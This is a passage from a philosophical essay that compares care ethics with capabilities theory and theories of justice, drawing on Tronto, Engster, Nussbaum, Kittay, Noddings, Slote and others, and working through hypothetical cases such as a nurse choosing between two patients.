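Suppose most people at the town's meeting have no frail relatives. They thank the daughters for their devotion and vote to leave things as they are. Engster feared such outcomes, so he proposed a fixed list of rights that no majority may vote away.

Tronto has never proposed leaving everything to a vote. In the 2024 interview she says she remains attached to the liberal state in the simple sense that freedom, autonomy and rights matter, and that the law should protect individual rights with due process. But these rights would not help the daughters much, because nobody has arrested or silenced them. They need a right to support, and Tronto leaves that to democratic politics.

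"Caring with" gives Tronto a stronger reply, since it requires the allocation itself to be consistent with equality, freedom and justice. The vote would fail this standard even if the town had counted it correctly. But if the standard can override the majority, the vote no longer settles what is just, and someone has to decide how the standard applies.

The difficulty is smaller when a decision damages the process that produced it. A daughter who spends every evening caring for her father cannot come to next year's meeting, so a vote that leaves her with that work gives her less say in later decisions. Anyone committed to democracy has a reason to reject such a vote, whatever they think about care. This argument protects people who would take part if they had the time, but it does much less for a man with advanced dementia, who will not take part however well the town looks after him. He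 has to rely on the people speaking for him, or on a right like the one Engster defends.

It also leaves out people the town never invited. In her review of *Caring Democracy*, Jenkins calls the lack of a clear definition of inclusion the book's "most glaring limitation", because Tronto assumes the borders of the nation-state while asking citizens to care beyond their own homes. Tronto's proposals about citizenship partly answer this criticism by including migrants who already work in the town, but they leave out people the town affects in other ways, such as patients in a country whose nurses it has recruited.

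After Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, Tronto had to consider bad choices by a real electorate. In *The meaning of Trump's election for caring democracy?*, written a week later, she recommends making common ground with people on the other side, lowering "the walls of fear" and only then asking everyone to give up their passes. This is sensible advice about persuasion, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered, because people who lack care have to wait until the persuading is done.

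### Is it only a wish that people cared more?

Engster also criticized Tronto's theory for relying on citizens who already care. He praised her for defining care as a practice, but objected that she did not suggest how to produce such citizens.

The criticism was fair to the books Engster had read, which Tronto wrote in the 1990s. *Caring Democracy* came out nine years later and explains in much more detail why people do not care more. Tronto does not rest her case on altruism, because if some people are simply altruistic and others are not, selfishness looks like a personal choice that is nobody else's business. She argues that social and political institutions support the selfishness of some people and the altruism of others. In the town, the owner's staff neglected their parents because they worked until six, not because they lacked sympathy. Changing their hours will produce more care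 even if nobody's character improves.

Tronto also denies that her proposal is utopian. She says in the 2024 interview that utopias usually require people to start again somewhere else, whereas she compares her approach to repairing a ship at sea with whatever is on board. Some governments have already begun this kind of repair. In the interview with Casalini and Re, she mentions a state agency for care in Uruguay and the "care districts" that Bogotá has made central to its planning. These examples show that care can become an aim of government, but they are weaker evidence for her theory. She has since said that care systems in Latin America still treat care as a service that the state delivers to individuals.

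Jenkins was frustrated that the book offered little direction beyond the "vague imperative" to rethink things, but she then found herself inventing alternatives and decided that this was the book's success. That may be enough for a reader, but a town council would want to know how often to meet, who should speak for people with dementia and what to do if the firm's owner stays away.

His absence would be the hardest problem, because the people who gain most from passes have the least reason to come and defend them. If only a caring public will set up fair meetings, and only fair meetings will make the public more caring, it is hard to see where to start. Tronto admits that getting people to judge good and bad care with one another is "the hardest thing to get started". Her best suggestion may be an older one, from 2014, that people keep fighting for a shorter working week and higher wages,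 though she thought they could not win if they accepted the market's terms. Workers have reasons of their own to want both, so these reforms do not have to wait for a caring majority. Shorter hours and better pay would give the daughter's brothers free evenings and make it harder for them to say they had no time.

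## Care and the capabilities approach compared

Before Tronto's town can divide the work of caring for its old people, someone has to say what those people should be able to count on. The economist Amartya Sen proposed the capabilities approach to answer that kind of question, and Martha Nussbaum turned it into a theory of justice. Its aims are so close to those of care ethics that Engster took much of his 2004 theory from Nussbaum.

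### From goods to capabilities

Sen set out the idea of capabilities in a 1979 lecture called "Equality of What?" Rawls had compared people by their shares of primary goods. Sen objected that people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. A child needs more protein than an adult, and a wheelchair user has to spend more to get around as well as someone who walks. Sen therefore compared people by what they are able to do and be, such as move about, be well fed or take part in politics. Each of these real opportunities is a capability.

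Reviewing Kittay's *Love's Labor* for The New York Review of Books in 2001, Nussbaum added that money alone cannot give a wheelchair user the same mobility as other people, because even a rich family cannot make a city's buses accessible. Sen's measure also captures the disadvantage of carers, which Kittay pointed out that Rawls's list of goods misses.

Rawls had a reason to resist Sen's proposal, because he identifies the least advantaged by income and wealth, which put everyone in a single order. With capabilities, if one person has better health and another has more say in politics, it is not obvious which of them is worse off. In *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003), a lecture that grew into her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum says Rawls was wise to see that his theory could not absorb the change. She gives up the single order instead. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum 2011)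 explains that the central capabilities differ in quality, so putting them on one numerical scale distorts them.

Sen did not say which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum finds this "too vague" for a theory of justice, because some freedoms are trivial, some are bad and some limit others. A landlord's freedom to evict tenants at will, for example, limits their freedom to make a home. She proposes ten central capabilities:

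1. *Life*: living to a normal age.
2. *Bodily health*: being healthy, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. *Bodily integrity*: moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. *Senses, imagination and thought*: using the mind in ways that education develops and freedom of expression protects.
5. *Emotions*: loving and grieving for others, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
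6. *Practical reason*: forming an idea of the good and planning one's life.
7. *Affiliation*: living with and for other people, who treat one as an equal.
8. *Other species*: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. *Play*: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment*: taking part in politics, owning property and working on fair terms.

Justice requires every society to bring all its citizens up to a threshold level of all ten capabilities. Each society sets its own thresholds, within reason, and Nussbaum leaves open how much inequality is acceptable above them. She made the list "intentionally demanding" (Nussbaum 2014) to give nations goals that are hard to meet.

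In Nussbaum's capabilities approach, governments owe people opportunities, and people decide whether to use them. Someone with enough food may fast, and a citizen with the right to vote may choose not to. This freedom to choose is her main protection against paternalism.

### Opportunities and the work behind them

Engster's definition of caring includes developing basic capabilities, and his list of rights largely overlaps with Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. Care theorists, however, look at the work of caring as well as its results. They ask who looked after whom, how attentively, and what burden the work placed on the carers.

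Sweden is an example of why this matters. Nussbaum takes her figures from the law professor Joan Williams, whose book she reviewed together with Kittay's. In 1986, when Sweden already had generous family policies, 43 percent of working women had part-time jobs, and women took fifty-two days of leave for every day men took. Someone who looked only at legal opportunities might conclude that Swedish men and women were equally free and simply wanted different things. Williams explains that men feared taking leave would hurt their careers, and that social norms often push women into caring.

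Nussbaum accepts this explanation, and her theory can accommodate it, since an opportunity that a woman can take only by leaving a child unattended is hardly a real one. But Tronto's question about who does the caring leads to the problem more quickly than Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities does.

The same difference appears in who has the duty. Nussbaum's list is mainly a guide for constitutions and governments. If a frail man cannot wash or feed himself, the state must see that somebody helps him, but the list doesn't settle whether that should be a nurse or his daughter. But it limits what anyone may ask of the daughter, because she is entitled to all ten capabilities too. If she loses her job, her health or her friends because she is nursing him, the state has failed her as well as him. Once she is above every threshold, though, the list, like Engster's theory, gives her little basis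 for complaint against brothers who never help, unless they leave the work to her because she is a woman.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. Tronto would probably agree, and would want to know who took part in drawing up Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Nussbaum has always allowed for additions to the list, but inviting comments is different from letting citizens help decide what is on it.

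### Do relationships matter in themselves?

Nussbaum follows Aristotle in seeing a human being as a social animal who shares ends with others, so that other people's good is part of a person's own. Two of her ten capabilities, emotions and affiliation, depend on having other people to love. But the capabilities belong to each person separately, and a relationship matters for justice because of what it does for the people in it.

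Suppose two sisters lose touch in middle age. Each has friends, a telephone and enough money for the train, so both still have the capability for affiliation but haven't used it with each other. Held would say that something has still been lost, because no new friend can replace someone who shared a childhood. She seems right, but a government shouldn't make sisters telephone each other. So the disagreement matters more for how people should live than for what their governments owe them.

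The difference between the two approaches matters politically when a public decision breaks up a relationship. A council may close a care home and move its residents to several better ones, where each has a larger room and more visitors. By Nussbaum's list of capabilities, all of them may have gained. Two women who have eaten breakfast together for nine years may disagree, and a care theorist would give their friendship weight from the start. Nussbaum could count the loss under emotions, but only if someone had noticed which residents were friends.

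### Why does anyone owe respect for dignity?

Nussbaum bases the ten capabilities on human dignity. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2008) treats their availability to all citizens as a hallmark of minimum justice. Engster objects that she assumes a duty to treat people with dignity and never argues for it. He asks why he must help others develop their capabilities, especially when doing so burdens him. Traditional natural law theory, which derives moral duties from human nature, could answer that God or nature commands it. Engster thinks Nussbaum keeps this theory's conclusion but drops the command that supported it. In his view, she gives no reason why others must foster certain capabilities just because human beings have them.

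Engster also doubts that Nussbaum's list is as neutral as she says. She believes that people with very different views of life could agree on it, but he argues that it depends on a particular idea of human flourishing, which will not persuade someone who thinks that domination and conflict are essential to living well.

The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis tries to avoid both difficulties by starting from practical reasoning, the thinking people do when they decide how to act. He holds that anyone who reasons honestly will see that certain things, such as life, knowledge, play and friendship, are good, that they are good for everybody, and that "I am I and you are you" is no reason to count one person's good above another's. In his view, once people have a modest share themselves, reason requires them to promote these goods in others.

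Engster replies that Finnis's argument works only if people are alike in the ways that matter. A nobleman who believes that peasants count for less may be wrong, but he is not reasoning badly from his own beliefs. In Engster's view, Finnis assumes equality in his definition of reasonableness and then presents it as a conclusion.

Other philosophers have similar doubts about dignity. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, find that Nussbaum has not developed the idea fully enough to rely on it as heavily as she does. Weithman argues that philosophers who move from dignity to particular entitlements rely on separate arguments for those entitlements. For instance, someone who says that leaving a sick woman untreated violates her dignity probably already believes that she has a right to treatment.

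Nussbaum does not try to convince an egoist, so she would be less troubled by this than Engster expects. She thinks that love, compassion and a desire for justice for its own sake, as well as mutual advantage, hold people together. She cites the growing inclusion of disabled people, which few could have supported for profit. This shows that many people have the motive her theory needs, but not that someone without the motive has the duty.

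Engster's own foundation is open to the same complaint. In 2004 he argued that people who want to live in a moral community should care for others. But someone who wants a moral community already accepts that other people count, which is what he accuses Nussbaum of assuming. His later argument from consistency requires less agreement at the outset, but an openly selfish person can still reject it.

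Engster can at least call such a man unfair, even if the man has no interest in dignity. Nussbaum can more easily account for duties to strangers on another continent, because she holds that they have a claim simply as human beings. Neither philosopher has shown that it would be irrational to reject the duty, so Engster's objection to Nussbaum is fair but gives little reason to prefer his theory.

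### Nussbaum's quarrel with Kittay

In her 2001 review, Nussbaum accepts most of Kittay's criticism of Rawls but rejects much of what Kittay proposes instead. She takes Kittay to want a welfare state that values security far more than liberty and acts as a "universal mother" to its citizens. Nussbaum says that being some mother's child is not enough for citizens, who also need liberty, a chance to plan their lives, and room to learn and imagine on their own.

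Nussbaum supports her argument with the cases of two boys. Her nephew Arthur, aged ten, has Asperger's syndrome and Tourette's syndrome. He knows a great deal about machines and relativity, but he could not learn in an ordinary classroom, and he finally began to make friends after a month in a class of children like himself. Jamie Bérubé, who has Down syndrome, did well with a mixture of ordinary and special classes. When his teacher asked the children what they wanted to be when they grew up, Jamie said "Big," while others gave answers like ballet dancer or fireman.

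A school that put both boys in one "special" class would be unfair to each. American law instead requires schools to write an individual education plan for every disabled child. Nussbaum calls this a liberal idea, because it treats each child as someone who will lead a life of his own. She thinks that even Sesha, who will never vote or write, needs freedom, meaning space to enjoy love, light and sound without confinement or mockery.

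The picture of a universal mother is unfair to Kittay, because doulia directs the state's support to carers and she does not want officials to supervise how families live. Nussbaum notes that Kittay's policies, including payment for carers, fit easily into a liberal theory. But Kittay does say more about security than about choice, and the case of the two boys shows what a theory of care would miss if it stopped at security.

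They also disagree about where care belongs. In 2001 Nussbaum was willing to add care to a revised list of primary goods, as Kittay had proposed. By 2003 she had changed her mind, arguing that care "is not a single thing" and so should not become an eleventh capability. Good care keeps a person healthy and safe, but it also stimulates the senses, provides affection, supports choice, protects self-respect and leaves time for play. Carers need all these things too, so care affects every capability on the list, both for them and for the people they care for.

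If care had its own heading in Nussbaum's list, a government might provide meals and baths and consider its duty done. Because care has no heading, the government still has to ask whether the people it feeds and washes have any friends. But things without a heading are easy to forget, as Kittay showed in her critique of Rawls. If thousands of carers lose sleep, work and company, a report on the ten capabilities will record these losses in different chapters, and a minister may never learn that they have one cause. The obvious remedy is to keep the ten entitlements and count care work separately, as Bhandary does with her map.

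### Kittay's answer

Kittay's most direct reply is a brief remark from 2011 that a theory based on capabilities avoids some of the faults of other theories but "does not address dependency head-on", and so still needs an ethic of care. As one reason, she writes in a footnote that capabilities presuppose an ability to act on the opportunities society offers, which some disabled people have only when they can depend on somebody else.

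Her other footnote criticises the theory more strongly. She quotes a British organisation of disabled people, which complained that professional services were turning its members into passive recipients. Kittay says that a capability theorist "can only be baffled" by this, since those services seem to be just what the theory requires. But Nussbaum's list includes practical reason and control over one's environment, so services that make people passive fail by her own standard. Kittay's first point is stronger, because Nussbaum would have to look at the relationship between helper and helped to find out whether it had happened.

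The deeper issue is dignity. Sesha will never reach the threshold for practical reason or political control, but Nussbaum uses the same list of capabilities for her as for everyone else, though she does not always hope that Sesha will reach the same level. Using one list makes clear that Sesha is a full human being and citizen, and reminds others why they should remove whatever obstacles they can. Nussbaum adds that Sesha is "crucially unlike a happy chimpanzee", because her abilities are tragically out of step with those of other human beings.

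American schools show the value of a single list of capabilities, because officials who may use a shorter list for some children can always find a child to apply it to. In 1892 the highest court of Massachusetts let the schools of Cambridge exclude a boy named John Watson because his appearance and behaviour disturbed the other children, although it admitted that he was neither harmful nor disobedient. Eighty years later a federal court ordered the schools of Washington to educate disabled children, and held that any shortage of money must not fall more heavily on them than on anyone else.

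But the list also describes a life worthy of human dignity. If a person must reach every threshold to have such a life, Sesha will never have one, however well others treat her. Buttrey (2020), in *Capable or Incapable?*, reports Kittay's argument that the unclear role of dignity in Nussbaum's approach leads to exclusion.

Nussbaum answers part of this. She rejects Kant's view that dignity comes from reason, and holds that human beings have the dignity of a needy, mortal kind of animal. An invulnerable being could not have this dignity, she says, just as a diamond could not have the beauty of a cherry tree in bloom. On this account, Sesha's need is itself a source of her claim, and nobody has to show that she can reason. Nussbaum's answer establishes what others owe Sesha, but it does less to remove the suggestion that her life falls short, which Nussbaum makes deliberately when she calls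 it partly tragic.

In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay argues that equal dignity cannot depend on what a person can do. She describes how the director of Sesha's new home was dismayed to see Sesha wheeled from the bathroom in a towel, through a corridor where young men might pass, and had her moved to a more private room. Kittay asks what the director was protecting, given that Sesha may not have minded. The director was not protecting a choice, since Sesha had made none. Even a woman with full use of her mind who cannot move her limbs can act on her choices only if she has a helper who does not replace them with the helper's own.

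The story suggests that people give a person dignity in practice by how they treat her, as well as by what they enable her to do. Nussbaum could put what happened in the corridor under affiliation, which includes not being humiliated, but the director saw that the towel mattered.

### Rivals or partners?

For the most part, the capabilities approach states what people are due, and care theories explain how they come to receive it. Kittay speaks of supplementing the one with the other. Suppose a town delivers a hot lunch every day to a widower who can no longer cook, and the driver keeps finding yesterday's tray untouched. On a literal reading of the list of capabilities, the man has the opportunity to eat. But if his dentures hurt, or he has not wanted food since his wife died, the opportunity is not a real one. The list gives the town a reason to send the lunch, but someone has to sit down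 with him to find out why he leaves it.

The division fails in two ways. Carers often have to work out what an entitlement means for a particular person as well as deliver it. Nobody could have concluded from item four alone that Sesha should have music. Care theorists also have their own accounts of what people are due. Engster's is a direct rival to Nussbaum's, with similar contents but a different foundation.

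They may also give different advice. Suppose the widower is clear-headed, has no pain and says he would rather not eat much any more. Nussbaum's preference for opportunity suggests that the town should keep offering lunch and let him decide. Engster judges care by an objective standard, so he has more reason to press the widower to eat. Kittay would look for help that the widower might still welcome, such as company at the table. Her advice is the best for whoever visits him, though Nussbaum best explains whether anyone may force him to eat.

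## Whether care needs justice as a separate value

Theories of care and of capabilities can both explain why somebody should sit down with the widower who leaves his lunch. Other cases involve fairness, such as the official with one budget for two groups and the daughter whose brothers never help. Care theorists usually dealt with these by appealing to rights, equality or democratic decisions, or left them to other values. This raises the question of whether care is a complete moral theory, one that can settle every kind of moral question without relying on an independent value.

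### A dilemma about the meaning of care

Anyone who thinks care doesn't need justice as a separate value faces a dilemma. If care means meeting people's needs attentively and competently, a caring person will miss some wrongs, because people can wrong one another without leaving any need unmet. If good care must also be fair and respect people's rights, a caring person will condemn those wrongs, but only because justice has become part of the definition of care. That would show only that the word "care" can cover both values, not that care can replace justice.

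A care theorist could avoid treating justice as a separate value by deriving fairness from care. One test is to imagine a person who understands needs, attention and good results but has never heard of fairness or rights. If fairness follows from care, she should be able to reach the right verdict for the right reason. Suppose someone steals a rich man's umbrella on a dry day. If she objects only that it might have rained, she seems to have the wrong reason.

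### A niece who is happy to help

A sixty-year-old woman moves in with her widowed uncle, who can no longer wash or cook for himself. She looks after him for fifty hours a week in return for her room and meals, worth about $14,000 a year. His two sons earn good salaries and would otherwise pay an aide $20 an hour, or $52,000 a year, so the arrangement saves them $38,000 a year. The niece is healthy, likes her uncle and says she is happy.

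The uncle and his niece both have what they need. Someone who judged only by needs could still worry about her future, since she may have no home or income when he dies. That is a serious objection in many real cases, but not if she has her own flat and pension. Inattention is not an obvious fault here either, because an attentive son who asked his cousin how she was would learn that she was content.

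The most promising reply uses Held's idea that care is a standard for relationships as well as for results. It would fault the sons for taking and giving nothing back. But many good caring relationships go one way, including the niece's with her uncle. The sons' case differs because they could do the work or pay for it but let the niece do it free, and objecting to that is a complaint about fairness. Kittay's principle of doulia would support the complaint, but she offers doulia as a principle of justice, and Engster's minimal theory leaves such complaints to other values.

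Noddings's ethic might even make things worse. Halwani (2003) explains that Noddings derives obligation from two sentiments. Natural caring is the sympathy that makes a mother want to look after her child. Ethical caring takes over when that sympathy runs out, and it comes from the carer's memory of natural caring and her wish to remain a caring person. On this view, when the niece feels used and doesn't want to get up, she should think about her ideal of herself, though it would be more useful to think about her cousins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics call care ethics a kind of slave morality.

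### One visit for two patients

A district nurse has time for one more visit on a Friday afternoon, and two men are waiting for her to change their dressings. Their wounds are equally bad, both live alone, and either will probably get an infection if he waits until Monday.

Attending to the men's needs gives her much guidance. She should visit one man rather than neither, check whether one wound is worse after all, and look for a neighbour or colleague who could help the other. But if their needs are equal and nobody else can come, she will meet the same amount of need whichever man she visits. She could toss a coin or go to the man who is better company. If she passes over a man because he is dull, he has a complaint that he would not have if he had lost a coin toss, even though he gets the same infection either way.

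A theory that gives weight to relationships may mislead a public nurse who must choose which of two men to go to. If she has known one of them for years, the theory gives her a reason to go to him. That would be a good reason for a friend, but not for a public nurse, since both men pay her wages through their taxes.

Noddings describes a similar choice in *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (Slote, Noddings and colleagues, 2010). Looking at a pile of charitable appeals, she admits that if she helps one more sufferer, "I must neglect the second one in line". She advises separating individual from collective responsibility, which is sensible for an exhausted donor. But the health service that employs the nurse is already a collective, and it still has to decide whom to help first.

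### A ballot in the bin

A prosperous woman in good health posts her ballot at every election. For twenty years a clerk at the town hall has recognised her envelope and thrown it away. None of the elections was close, and she never finds out.

Voting helps people meet their needs, which is partly why Engster's 2004 list includes it. This is a good reason to hold elections, but it doesn't explain why the clerk has wronged this woman, whose neighbours have the same needs and vote the same way. Humiliation doesn't explain it either, since she feels none. The clerk may even be fond of her and think the party she supports would be bad for her.

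Almost everyone will still say that the clerk has wronged the woman, because she had a right to have her vote counted. A care theorist might answer that citizens need others to treat them as equals, so the clerk has left a need unmet. But nobody could discover this need the way a nurse discovers thirst, because knowing that the woman has it depends on already knowing what equality requires. The answer therefore widens the definition of care to include justice.

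### Noddings and the view that care is enough

Held and Slote disagree about whether Noddings thought care was enough on its own. Held reads her as wanting care to replace justice as the central concept of morality. Slote says in *Caring versus the Philosophers* (1999) that Noddings and Gilligan both wanted to limit the scope of caring and leave justice, rights and autonomy a somewhat independent role. Held's reading fits Noddings's work in 1984, when she warned against visions of perfect justice, and Slote's fits her later work on social policy.

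By 2010 Noddings accepted at least one firm rule. She wrote in the symposium that a commitment to caring forbids anyone to inflict pain deliberately. The rule protects even a man who has assaulted someone and says that the victim "had it coming". A carer may be unable to feel with him, but will not let others hurt him, and will remain ready to care if he shows fear or pain. So Noddings reaches something close to a right against torture without starting from rights. Her argument depends on the pain torture causes, so it does not cover the clerk or the uncle's sons, who cause none.

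In *Caring's "Third"*, Stengel (2009) defends Noddings by denying that hers is a theory of individual obligation. Halwani had objected that a carer would seem obliged to support another person's project even when it clearly harmed that person. Stengel answers that caring doesn't require anything, and that Noddings's ethic instead prompts people to ask whether a caring relation exists and, when it does not, to talk and interpret one another's needs.

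This weakens Halwani's objection, but it doesn't help the niece. She and her uncle have an excellent caring relation, so nothing prompts anyone to talk about her wages. If Noddings is not trying to explain what people owe one another, it is unfair to blame her for leaving things out, but somebody still has to explain it.

### Slote: justice from caring motives

Slote makes the boldest claim for care, that whatever is valid in ideals of justice is based on caring. He distinguishes the intense concern people have for those they know from a humanitarian concern for people in general. A good person balances the two so that neither dwarfs the other, and an action is right if it shows this balance and wrong otherwise. In his later version, an action is wrong if it shows a lack of full empathic concern for others (*From Enlightenment to Receptivity*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). According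 to Kito's *From Personal to Political* (2019), Slote extends this to politics by treating laws and institutions as analogous to individual conduct.

Slote uses the example of a woman who loves her two children equally to answer the objection that balance may be fairness under another name. She needs no rule telling her to treat them equally, because equal love already leads her to divide her attention roughly equally. The review of *Morals from Motives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a father with one able-bodied and one disabled child, who may spend more time on the disabled child even if dividing his time differently would do the two of them more good overall.

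Slote intends his principle as a standard for judging people and does not expect them to consult it. Someone attacked with a meat cleaver may defend himself without first checking that morality permits self-defence. A husband who needs a moral principle to decide whether to save his drowning wife has "one thought too many", a phrase Slote takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams.

This is a good answer for families. A mother with one concert ticket and two children might toss a coin out of love, because she could not bear to prefer either of them. But the nurse does not love her patients equally, and nobody expects her to. If she ought to be equally concerned for them while they are in her charge, that requirement must come from something other than her feelings. Slote also says the balance he has in mind is not exact equality, whereas the two men are due exactly equal chances.

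Slote also tries to fit a rule against killing within caring. Faced with seven people they love, most people would rescue six rather than one, but few would kill one to save the other six. Slote believes love itself makes people refuse. A review of *From Enlightenment to Receptivity* raises a doubt about a related case, an operation that would harm one person to benefit others. If a doctor refuses out of empathy for that person, the empathy is one-sided, because empathy for the recipients would count in favour of operating.

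The British philosopher John Cottingham makes similar criticisms in the 2010 symposium. Slote discusses a choice between rescuing a few trapped miners and saving more lives in the future, and Cottingham thinks a calculation of numbers explains what Slote attributes to empathy. He also thinks that explaining the rule against stealing, or respect for autonomy, by empathy misses the value at stake.

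The discarded ballots illustrate this last objection. A clerk who fully felt what it was like to be the voter would know that she wants her vote to count, and he might stop throwing her ballot away. But he would stop to avoid frustrating her, just as he might turn down loud music, and he would still not understand that he had no right to throw the ballot away.

Empathy is also uneven. Slote and Noddings agree that people may do more for those near them, partly because empathy weakens with distance, and Noddings cites evidence from evolutionary biology that people relate most easily to those of similar genetic heritage. This may be a realistic starting point for an ethic of giving, but it is a poor one for a judge, who must not be gentler with defendants who remind him of his son. Noddings thinks people can correct themselves. She borrows the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's example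 of a mother-in-law who suspects that she has been snobbish and jealous, and decides to look at her son's wife again because she thinks she may have been unfair.

### Principles that carers already use

In *Care, gender and justice*, Diemut Bubeck (1995) argues that carers cannot do without principles of justice. The book starts from women's unpaid work at home, which theorists of social justice had ignored although it exposes women to exploitation. As Held explains the argument, carers have limited time and strength, so they must constantly decide how to respond to several people who need them. They rely, often without saying so, on two principles, to minimise harm and to give people equal care. Bubeck concludes that "considerations of justice arise from within the practice of care itself".

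The two principles determine what the nurse should do. She would minimise harm by going to the man with the worse wound, but neither wound is worse, so under equality in care she should give each man the same chance.

A question can arise within a practice without the practice answering it. Friends who eat together have to divide the bill, and knowing about food will not help them do it. Caring for two people raises the question of who comes first, and a carer needs some idea of fairness to answer it. Held thinks Bubeck's account of care comes too close to a utilitarian concern with meeting needs. If meeting needs were all that mattered, a nurse choosing between two patients with equal needs would have no reason to toss a coin. So Bubeck's principle of equality seems to be separate from care, something good carers happen to need.

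This is even clearer for exploitation. A carer who divides her time among several people is asking who should receive her care, not why she is the one giving it. Bubeck answers the second question by looking at the sexual division of labour. Society expects women to be carers, and their unpaid work leaves them less able than men to take paid jobs. On Bubeck's account, the niece's complaint is justified because the sons gain from work that she does for nothing, even though she is content to do it. The thesis *Caring for Justice, Justifying Care* similarly argues that feminist principles of justice strengthen care ethics where it tends to marginalise carers politically.

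### Compassion from strangers

The British political philosopher Susan Mendus argues that care and justice correct each other. Care theorists usually write from the carer's side, but in *Different Voices, Still Lives* (1993), Mendus asks what it is like to receive care. Sympathy from a friend is usually welcome, but from a better-off stranger it can be offensive, because people in need often want others to recognise their claims. Relying on compassion in place of justice led to some of the worst features of the Victorian Poor Law. The founders of the modern welfare state deliberately replaced the model of the rich caring for the poor with one in which everyone is entitled to help.

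Mendus argues that care theorists face a dilemma. If they confine caring to the family, governments will leave it to women. She quotes the 1981 British policy paper *Growing Older*, which said that care in the community "must increasingly mean care by the community". In practice, Mendus says, this meant care by women. If care theorists extend caring to public policy, they risk turning entitlements back into charity.

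The danger is real, but it depends on understanding care as compassion. If care is the work of meeting needs, a nurse can provide it to a patient who has a legal right to her visit, and he need not feel grateful. A narrower version of Mendus's point still holds. The nurse's kindness and skill do not create the patient's right, and without that right he would depend on someone continuing to be kind.

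Mendus also thinks care ethics can correct a mistake in theories of justice, which tend to picture people as choosing their obligations, when many obligations come with roles they did not choose. She illustrates this with Sophocles' Antigone, who is a sister, a daughter and a citizen. The king forbids her to bury her brother, and she cannot satisfy the duties of all three roles or honourably give any of them up. Mendus sees the same conflict, on an ordinary scale, in women who combine motherhood with other work.

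This helps explain why the niece's willingness doesn't settle her case. She may have agreed because she was the unmarried woman in the family and everyone assumed she would. We need justice to decide what the sons owe her, and attention to roles to explain how she came to owe so much. Mendus does not say which value should give way when they conflict, and a tragedy is unlikely to provide an answer.

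### Care inside an impartial theory

Others would keep existing theories of justice and include care in them. According to Held, the American philosopher Stephen Darwall suggests simply adding care to the concerns of the dominant moral theories. Marcia Baron, a Kantian, makes room for partiality by distinguishing two levels of impartiality, much as Barry does.

Miller's *A Kantian Ethic of Care?* (2005) describes such an addition in more detail. It proposes a duty to protect and strengthen the agency (the ability to act for oneself) of people in need. The duty requires action, whatever the carer feels, and allows many kinds of care. It limits how much carers must sacrifice and rules out paternalism.

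Theories of this kind have little trouble with the three cases. The voter and the two patients have equal standing from the start, and a Kantian can say that the sons are treating their cousin as a convenience.

Care theorists often object that impartial principles make people overlook the particular person in front of them. But *Abstraction and Justification in Moral Theory* points out that abstract reasoning can justify a way of acting without being how people should think when they act. Slote uses the same distinction to defend his own theory. If it means that a husband can save his wife without first consulting Slote's principle, then he can also do so without consulting Kant's.

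Held has a better objection: these theories give partial relationships no place in their foundations. Miller's duty to strengthen agency, for example, does much less for someone like Sesha, who will never act for herself in many ways but loves music and company. A Kantian could stretch the idea of agency to include Sesha's pleasure in music, but would then be borrowing from care, just as a care theorist who counts an equal vote as a need borrows from justice. The dilemma therefore also threatens impartial theories, and gives no reason to think that justice is complete either.

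### Care as a theory of right action

Most care ethicists have avoided giving a general account of which actions are right, and critics sometimes dismiss their work as "under-theorized". In *From care ethics to pluralist care theory*, Gary replies that critics must first deal with recent work on what gives care its moral authority and what grounds people's responsibilities.

The philosopher Steven Steyl has gone further than most in this direction. In *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care* (2019), he defines care minimally as a response to need and considers it a virtue similar to charity. In *Caring Actions* (2020), he argues that an action is caring if it aims to meet needs, and that those needs concern people's flourishing. On this view, a man who cooks soup for a sick friend has cared for her even if she can't keep it down.

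Steyl also argues that care ethicists should stop refusing to provide a theory of right action. He thinks the theory should rest on a single basic claim about care and explain care in terms of flourishing. This view faces the dilemma directly, because if a theory has only one basic value, no other basic value can explain how somebody is wronged without being in need.

Steyl can give a better reply than most by appealing to flourishing. An Aristotelian can say that taking part in politics helps make a life go well, and that people can lack it without knowing. The voter believes she has taken part in twenty years of elections, but she hasn't taken part in any of them, so we can recognize her loss as important without appealing to rights.

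But suppose the clerk counts her vote once and his friends' votes twice. She now takes part fully, and her own life is no worse. He has still cheated her, because she lacks equality with other people, and nobody can see that by looking at her life alone.

Steyl's 2019 view avoids this difficulty because Aristotelians can treat care and justice as two separate virtues among several. The clerk can then be both kind and unjust. This describes him sensibly, but it abandons the aim of relying on a single value.

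*Care and Moral Theory*, edited by Engster and Steyl (2027), is a collection on whether care ethics should be a moral theory. Its premise is that some features that distinguish care ethics from its rivals are ones philosophers normally expect a moral theory to have. In their chapters, Held treats care ethics as a moral theory and Engster calls it an "anti-theory moral theory". Engster has already accepted that care may not be the best guide to stark conflicts. A theory can reasonably admit such limits, but it is then incomplete in the sense that matters here.

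### Does Held escape the dilemma?

Held explicitly keeps justice as a distinct value within her wider framework of care. She also says that the ethics of care may lack the theoretical resources to deal with questions of justice. Brown Coverdale, reviewing a 2015 collection that Engster co-edited, reports that in it Held distinguishes her view from that of Slote, who thinks a complete moral theory can be based on caring alone.

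Held therefore escapes the dilemma by giving up the claim that causes it. But she is not consistent about fairness. Part of her case for putting care first was that a parent who cares well for two children will also treat them fairly. Yet she also writes, "Equitable caring is not necessarily better caring, it is fairer caring." The first claim implies that good care includes some fairness, while the second implies that a parent may care well and still be unfair. Held could reply that favouritism usually harms the neglected child and so is a failure of care too. That would be true of most families, but it would not help with the nurse, who harms one of the two men whichever she chooses.

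The thesis *The Moral Necessity of Care* puts care first in a more radical way. It argues that nobody can make sense of morality without caring, so care underlies all moral thinking. This may well be right, since someone to whom nothing mattered would have no use for justice. But caring in this sense includes a judge's concern for correct procedure and a miser's concern for his money, so it can't show which concerns should prevail.

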